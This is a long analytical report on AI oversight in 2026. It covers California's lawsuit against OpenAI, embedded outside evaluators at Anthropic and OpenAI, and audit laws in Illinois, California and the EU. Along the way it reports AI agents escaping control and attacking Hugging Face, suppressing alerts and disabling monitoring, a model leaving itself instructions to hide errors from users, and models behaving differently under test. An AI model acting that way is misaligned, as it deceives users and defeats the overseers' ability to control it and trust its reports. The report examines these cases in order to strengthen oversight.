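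The central claim about honesty is that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

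If OpenAI's staff saw that agents were escaping and the company continued to promise constant oversight, its assurances were dishonest. If nobody noticed, the assurances were wrong but may have been sincere. The company's internal messages and monitoring logs from June and July could show which happened, but outsiders can seldom get such evidence without a court order.

According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", but the others may have been much less serious, since a loss of control could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to a coordinated break-in. IBTimes UK's *California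 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

Even so, the public had an incomplete picture two months after OpenAI published its disclosure framework. Part of the gap may be innocent, since OpenAI had said it was still reviewing its models' past activity, and a company may reasonably want to understand an incident before describing it. But without the state's investigation, outsiders would not have known how many cases there were.

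The state says it has learned little about the 80 cases beyond their number. In the complaint, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and describes its answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The office also says OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Without the dates, causes and consequences of the incidents, the state cannot tell whether OpenAI keeps making the same mistake or has fixed it.

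Other states have pressed OpenAI for information. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a joint letter in which attorneys general assert that the company may have broken state and federal consumer protection and data privacy laws.

### OpenAI's reply, and the cost of candour

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what went wrong, had published technical and independent reports, and would continue to work constructively with the attorney general's office.

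He has a point about the rest of the industry, since NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they should not have. This weakens Bonta's claim that the problem comes only from OpenAI's culture. But it is not evidence against the allegations about OpenAI's own assurances or its replies to the subpoenas.

OpenAI could also object that the state is using its disclosures against it. According to the Associated Press, the state's complaint cites an early October report in which OpenAI revealed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off automated monitoring. It also cites OpenAI's later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers may conclude, as the economic model of self-reporting predicts, that their lawyers should read such reports before publication.

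Prosecutors could encourage candour by reducing penalties for early and complete disclosure. California would then have to distinguish what OpenAI volunteered from what it revealed only under investigation. Judging by the complaint, the state seems to think OpenAI revealed much more under investigation than it volunteered.

### The agreement of 2025

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and when it restructured in 2025 it needed to satisfy California Attorney General Bonta that it would protect the charity's assets. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), released by his office on 28 October, announced that a lengthy investigation and negotiations had secured concessions from the company, including that "safety will be prioritized".

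The agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by POLITICO. A committee like this is easier to check than a general promise to prioritise safety, because an investigator can ask for its minutes and learn what it knew. But its members depend on what OpenAI's staff tell them, so they could not have known that agents had escaped if the staff did not know.

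A coalition of campaign groups has asked Bonta to evaluate how well OpenAI's foundation is keeping to the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project. The groups also want an independent valuation of the foundation's assets, so their concerns go beyond safety.

### Does the lawsuit ask for a monitor?

The complaint's title lists an order to end the alleged nuisance, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. IBTimes UK reports that the state also wants OpenAI to restore money gained through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of misleading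 statements.

The injunction would probably matter more. The suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The monitoring would apparently be automated and run by OpenAI itself. Neither the title of the complaint nor any of these press accounts mentions an independent monitor.

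A judge could still add a monitor to an injunction, as Judge Cote did in Apple's e-books case. At OpenAI, the monitor would need access to the testing environments and the raw logs of the agents' actions. A monitor who could read only the company's policies would have been unlikely to discover the July attack. If the court orders better safeguards without appointing anyone to inspect them, California will have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own reports to learn whether they work.

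## What can outside evaluators see and publish inside AI companies?

California is using subpoenas and a lawsuit to get records of OpenAI's failures. In autumn 2026, two AI developers began giving outsiders access voluntarily. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk staff. On 16 November, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations, including METR. The evaluators with the deepest access can publish conclusions the companies dislike, but the companies can remove some of the evidence before publication, so readers may have to trust the evaluators.

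### Reviewing a company's own risk report

Before these programmes, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release or reviewed documents the company had written. They often had limited access to the models, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026).

A review that METR published in May 2026 illustrates what an outsider can learn from documents. It covered one section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any of its weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR used the section itself, some non-public material that Anthropic supplied for the review, and information from an earlier review.

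Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research while people still did part of the work.

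METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on this evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had found that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them.

That last reason holds only for models already on the market. If a company uses a new model only internally, outsiders have no experience with it to compare with the company's account.

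METR published two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The original covers the section as METR received it, and the updated version covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, in substance if not word for word. METR promised a further update if the published changes materially affected its opinions, and recommended that people read the original. Publishing both versions was sensible because if a reviewer publishes only the later one, a company can quietly correct a miscounted answer without the public learning of the mistake.

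METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine everything Anthropic had left out. The section relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal tests of research ability and the full survey results. The reviewers state that they did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence. They had been better placed to judge this the year before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic gave them both redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work.

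Companies also controlled what evaluators could publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and the reasoning they write out as they work. METR then wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

OpenAI's contracts were stricter. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The sample clauses it released treated both the output of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results.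 This rules out a fee for a favourable verdict, but assessors could still be influenced by the hope of being hired again.

Even with better contracts, an evaluator who reads only a company's documents will miss what the company has missed, as OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face. Someone with access to the raw records might have noticed the attack.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI developers to improve their models more slowly. The first step in his plan was embedded evaluators, and he named METR as a suitable choice. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would also admit independent evaluators, with "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

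Employees can usually search internal documents, follow their colleagues' discussions and ask questions of people on other teams, but they have to keep the company's secrets. An outside evaluator needs the same access and the freedom to publish what they find. The two are hard to combine because a company will show less to someone who may publish it.

The companies and the evaluators spent the following weeks negotiating over this. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, cited a person familiar with the discussions who said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to the risks of its models.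 Details of a model's training, for example, can help a competitor copy it and help an evaluator work out why it misbehaves.

On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in its negotiations, and the company announced its programme the next day.

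### METR's desks at Anthropic

The six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

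Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share details, after internal approval, when the question is important enough. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* also reports that the six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

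Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories the two sides defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because an evaluator's complaint about an unjustified redaction could hurt the company more than the original passage would.

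Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has this level of access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute.

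Anthropic is also testing its models with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have separately agreed to put at least $1 billion each into developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could lose a lot of business if Faculty published a harsh assessment. TÜV SÜD allegedly faced similar pressure when it certified Vale's dam.

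METR has less of this problem because it runs on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the credits that pay for using a model. A developer that disliked a report could withhold the access and tokens METR needs for its next project, so even an evaluator that takes no payment can have a reason to keep a company happy.

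Anthropic compared its programme to the resident examiners in large banks, though it admitted the comparison was imperfect. Banks cannot choose their examiners, whose agency can punish them, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish. Some of the New York Fed's examiners grew deferential to the banks even with legal powers behind them. METR's team will share offices with Anthropic employees who may well have similar backgrounds and worries about AI, and who can choose whether to help.

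Large banks also have far more examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents, and some material to go unread. His firm sells security services and has no inside knowledge of the programme, but a team of six does have to choose between investigating a few questions thoroughly and covering many lightly.

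Companies have some reason to be cautious about admitting more people. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year. The key only gave access to models that were already public, but an evaluator with employee-like access holds much more valuable secrets and may have a smaller security team than the developer.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

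METR had started another investigation at Anthropic before the embedded programme began. From 12 August to 29 October, a team examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave the team scores for unreleased models and estimates of how models were progressing, and let it interview researchers. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions.

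In a report published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, and believed that AI was responsible for much of the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and looked at other internal data. METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

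Nobody could have established this from the public version alone. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that much of the acceleration came from models Anthropic had not released, so there was no public experience of the kind METR had relied on in May. The finding is good evidence that evaluators with access to internal data can correct a company's self-report, and Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing METR to publish it.

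Some of METR's evidence was still self-reported. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR had criticised Anthropic six months earlier for relying on this sort of self-assessment. The benchmark scores were firmer evidence, though the index that combined them was Anthropic's own. METR estimated that the scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

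Under the agreement for this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has over the embedded team's work. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. In a statement reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

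In one of its most worrying findings, METR reported that it had seen no significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop the acceleration from continuing. But according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. This weakened the finding because sceptics cannot check the analysis for errors, and METR itself said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

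McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The second reason is a serious safety argument, but both reasons apply to the same passages, so an outsider cannot tell how much Anthropic removed to protect the public and how much to protect its business. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and some investors may have read a report of very fast progress as good news.

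Even in redacted form, the report helped people check one of Anthropic's commitments. The company's safety framework includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as the work of her colleagues, compared the report with the framework and said it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the framework. Cotra's reading was not an official finding, but without the report, outsiders would have had little basis for asking Anthropic whether it had crossed the threshold.

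### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI gave each of its four organisations a separate job, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect this.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It will also assess OpenAI's automated monitoring.
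- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's behaviour late in training.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

OpenAI says the assessors will have some of the same resources as its own researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of models saved partway through training). According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can set its own priorities and choose its own experiments within the training run it is studying. OpenAI had agreed to the assessment of its monitoring only in preliminary form.

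Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to verification. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal shows some independence, but Goodfire's managers also know how much the company they are assessing might pay for their firm.

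The table compares Apollo's terms, the most detailed that OpenAI and its assessors have made public, with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about models covertly working against their developer |
| Duration | Six people; no end date reported | Six people for four months |
| Systems | Internal tools on a par with risk staff, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records, for agreed claims and periods |
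| Contact with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Payment | METR accepts none for its work, but has received access and tokens | OpenAI's stated policy in 2025 was to offer payment to all outside assessors |
| Other business with the company | Tests of models before release; reviews of risk reports | Tests of models before release |
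| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to publish | No company veto | Two reports; information from employees only on certain conditions |

Apollo Research has been testing OpenAI's models before release for some time, most recently GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Apollo's *Scheming research* page. This gives Apollo useful experience, but also a relationship with OpenAI that it may want to keep.

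### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will test whether OpenAI can support four statements about "subversion", meaning a model's covert efforts to undermine the controls on itself or on later models:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its controls.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it into doing so.
3. It has not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using it.
4. If it did, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

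To check the first claim, Apollo can examine the tasks in a training run and what the model was rewarded for. If the model was rewarded for appearing to finish a task while hiding a mistake, training may have taught it to conceal things. This is a reasonable concern because OpenAI has disclosed that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

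Evaluators can also use training data to judge whether a good test result is meaningful. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, gave the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being switched off. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, he argued that only someone with the training data and test records could establish whether the company had trained the model to pass.

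Tests of the second claim could fail in the same way as the EPA's tests of Volkswagen cars. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a model that passes every test may be safe or may have detected the tests. Records from ordinary use inside the company, which Apollo will examine for the third claim, are a useful second source because they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

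The third claim depends on the fourth, because if a model could plan subversion without leaving a detectable trace in its reasoning, clean records would be weak evidence that it had never tried. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining three claims, which makes sense because those three have to be judged together.

An outsider can test these claims much better than a general promise of strict control, because evidence could contradict each one. But Apollo can investigate them only for the models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI therefore knows in advance where the assessors will look, as Carnival did with many of its ships. A favourable report would cover only those models and periods, so it would not cover an agent that misbehaved in another project.

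OpenAI can also withhold information that would be technically infeasible to provide, could create a security risk or would expose its intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo has no simple way to test that promise, since it may not know what OpenAI has withheld.

### What an employee can tell an assessor

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI selects the employees who may speak to the assessors. If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

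Apollo must then confirm what it hears before publishing it. Suppose an approved engineer tells the team that a training run rewarded a model for hiding errors. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, for example in the training records. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo cannot publish the information, but it can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

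There is a reasonable case for this rule. An engineer may misremember a training run or know only part of what happened, and a published report that repeats the mistake can do harm. An attestation also puts the company on record. In California, where developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, the company's statement could carry more legal weight than an engineer's remark.

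This arrangement gives OpenAI the most control when Apollo most needs the employee. If the records already prove what the engineer said, Apollo can publish without an attestation. If the company kept no records, or the engineer is describing what a manager told the team to ignore, the interview may be the only evidence. Readers would learn from a disclosed refusal that something was missing, but probably not whether it was a minor uncertainty or a serious failure.

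Requiring company approval for each employee who speaks to outsiders has a similar effect. The people most likely to know about a problem that managers have overlooked may not be approved, and someone who has to involve the company before speaking may decide not to speak. Delegated staff at Boeing who knew of a hazard had no way to reach an outsider. OpenAI's staff can reach one, but the company can see who does.

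Apollo has been open about these limits and said that OpenAI's permission to explain them publicly was an essential part of the agreement. It believes a truly independent assessment needs employee-level access, including to any records a developer might want to hide, and called the pilot an ambitious first step. The agreement is a clear improvement on OpenAI's contracts of a year earlier, which required the company's approval for every publication.

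### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Many AI safety researchers think it did not. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She compared their position to that of an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and had no Slack.

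Access to Slack matters to evaluators because formal documents usually record what a company decided, while messages can also record who objected, what staff noticed first and how long they waited before telling anyone.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, praised the choice of assessors and noted that it was voluntary, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord it had signed in late September, without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge, though he hoped the pilot would lead to it.

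OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said the company expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learned so that the industry could establish best practices. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to obtain company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing the key safety claims.

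OpenAI's programme can be compared with Altman's own words, even though there is no accepted industry standard and several groups have only recently proposed one. An employee can usually talk to colleagues without the company's permission and read messages about the work. The programme falls short of that, at least for Apollo. A month earlier, Anthropic had shown that a developer could promise broader access, but METR's team there has yet to publish a report, so outsiders cannot tell how the promise works in practice.

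Narrow access may let four specialist organisations learn more about their defined questions than six people trying to follow an entire company would. METR's freedom to choose its own experiments within OpenAI's largest training run may be especially valuable. But OpenAI chose the areas to examine, and the July attack came from a part of its testing that it had believed was under control. A developer that wanted both depth and breadth could keep the specialist projects and add a small team with permission to look anywhere.

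### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety over allegations that they had shared information with METR. They deny the allegations. The dismissals have made the question of contact between staff and outside evaluators more pressing. The three have since said they worry that OpenAI is retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators.

One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI announced its agreements, he wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors really had employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak knows how OpenAI works with evaluators, but he is in dispute with the company, so his account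 of its motives calls for some caution. The terms Apollo published do, however, support his point about access.

A developer has a legitimate interest in stopping staff from passing secrets to outsiders without permission. But whatever happened in this case, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, even ones the agreement allows. A list of approved employees offers some protection to the people on it, because they know the company has agreed to the conversation, but it does little for a colleague who has seen something alarming and is not on the list.

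METR's October proposal for private interviews would help with this, provided the developer also promised in writing not to punish anyone for what they said. To protect real secrets, managers could tell evaluators which subjects were confidential and rely on redaction before publication, instead of controlling who may speak.

Apollo has not announced when its four-month pilot will begin. Even if the pilot started on the day OpenAI announced it, it would run until mid-March 2027, so by early December 2026 outsiders could judge the programme only by its terms.

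## Which laws and agreements require outside checks on AI developers?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit their embedded evaluators, and few laws would require them to admit others. Illinois is the first American state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor, starting in January 2028. The European Commission has had the power to test models itself since August 2026. California has set rules for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Six companies have promised the White House that they will use an outside auditor or evaluator, but courts cannot enforce the promise. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go furthest because its verifiers would judge whether a company's safety measures are good enough.

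| Instrument | Who is covered | What is checked | Who chooses and pays the checker | Who sees the result | What follows a bad result | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model trained on over 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Whether the company follows its own safety framework and the law's publication rules | The developer | The public and state officials, after redaction | A civil penalty if the attorney general proves a violation | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
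| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors; no developer has to hire one | Controls a company needs in order to comply with state law | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | Nothing automatic | Criteria by 1 January 2028; registration from 1 January 2029 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it and have models posing "systemic risk" | How dangerous the model is | The developer appoints the evaluator | The Commission's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The developer must weigh it before release | In use since August 2025 |
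| EU Commission evaluation | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Compliance with the AI Act, or systemic risk | The Commission | The Commission | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model | August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Mainly internal controls | The company | Nobody has an enforceable right to see it | No court can act on it | Signed 29 September 2026 |
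| FRONTIER Act (bill) | "Very large" frontier developers | Whether the framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk | Licensed verifiers would compete for the work | Depends on the final text | Emergency orders if a catastrophe is imminent | Not law |

### What an Illinois auditor can check

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that its annual audit requirement goes significantly further than the laws in California and New York.

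The audit required by Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers compliance with one section of the law. That section imposes much the same duties as California's SB 53 on safety frameworks, model reports and false statements, so the auditor examines both what the company does and whether its statements are true. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the audit need not establish whether a company left an incident unreported, although it should cover the company's procedures for identifying incidents.

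The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted copies of everything it has published under the law. An auditor could argue that this covers the raw logs of what AI agents did during testing. The law does not mention staff interviews or the right to run a model, so auditors may have to negotiate for both. The developer may also make them read documents on its premises and limit their notes and copies. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without a copy of a document will find it harder to defend a finding that the company disputes.

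The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

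State officials can request access to the report, but the law grants it "with redactions", so the attorney general may start with no more evidence than the public has. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain one, perhaps through an investigation.

An unfavorable audit carries no penalty itself, but it can lead to one. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is at most 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, and the bad publicity may cost it more.

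The Illinois law forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. It does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract, like the one Vale reportedly gave TÜV SÜD, would disqualify an auditor. The law also does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or prevent it from replacing a strict one. Gujarat's pollution audits produced false readings despite a three-year limit, and Illinois has no equivalent of the backchecks that exposed them.

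### California's rules for auditors nobody has to hire

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who wants to sell or carry out certain AI audits in California to register with the state first. SB 813 creates an additional status, "independent verification organization", for auditors who can show they know how to assess an AI system's risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria.

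The first law does not require any developer to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit, according to its final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A company might still want an audit to reassure customers or to help it in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Earlier drafts offered developers a much bigger reward for certification. One would have made it a defence to liability for injury or property damage. A later one would have had courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Dropping these clauses gave companies less reason to seek an audit, but it was probably wise. Under the first of those drafts, a company with a lenient auditor could have used its certificate as a defence against claims by the people it harmed.

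Legislators also narrowed what the audits examine. An earlier version described in a California State Assembly committee analysis included assessments of a model against an "advanced safety standard". The final definition covers only the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, that mostly means complying with SB 53 and the company's own framework.

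AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose more about the limits of their audits than Illinois law does. The report must list matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). But the auditor gives this report to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Verification organisations will report to the legislature each year on their methods and funding, but not on their findings at particular companies.

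The independence rules forbid auditors from checking their own work. They also bar a person from auditing a former employer for a year if the job involved the matter under audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while working on the audit, so they could accept an offer the day after it ended. By contrast, a company cannot hire its former Justice Department monitor for at least two years. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of the independence rules.

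### Testing the model in Europe

The Illinois audit covers the previous year, so a dangerous model could have been in use for months before an auditor examined how the company assessed it. Outside checks come earlier under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, before releasing it.

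A signatory can skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, which the signatory initially judges for itself. The second is when it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

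The second exception is reasonable in a field with so few evaluators, but a developer could make itself more likely to qualify by offering poor terms. A call that gives evaluators two weeks and no freedom to publish may attract nobody suitable. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, receives the developer's report on the model, including any external evaluations, so it can at least ask why the search failed.

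Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the law behind it, the AI Act, is mandatory. The Act requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model and reduce those risks, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the Act covers more companies. Developers that have not signed the Code must show the Commission that they comply in some other way.

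Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself if the information a company supplied is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

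This is the only arrangement already in force in which the developer does not choose the checker and the checker's employer can punish the developer. The Commission does not have to evaluate every model, however, so a developer may never face such a test. The likelihood of a test will depend on how many specialists the AI Office can hire and how often it is willing to act without a warning.

### The White House Accord

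On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. A company can apparently use either an auditor or an evaluator for the outside check, so it can choose between a broad review of its controls and a narrow technical study.

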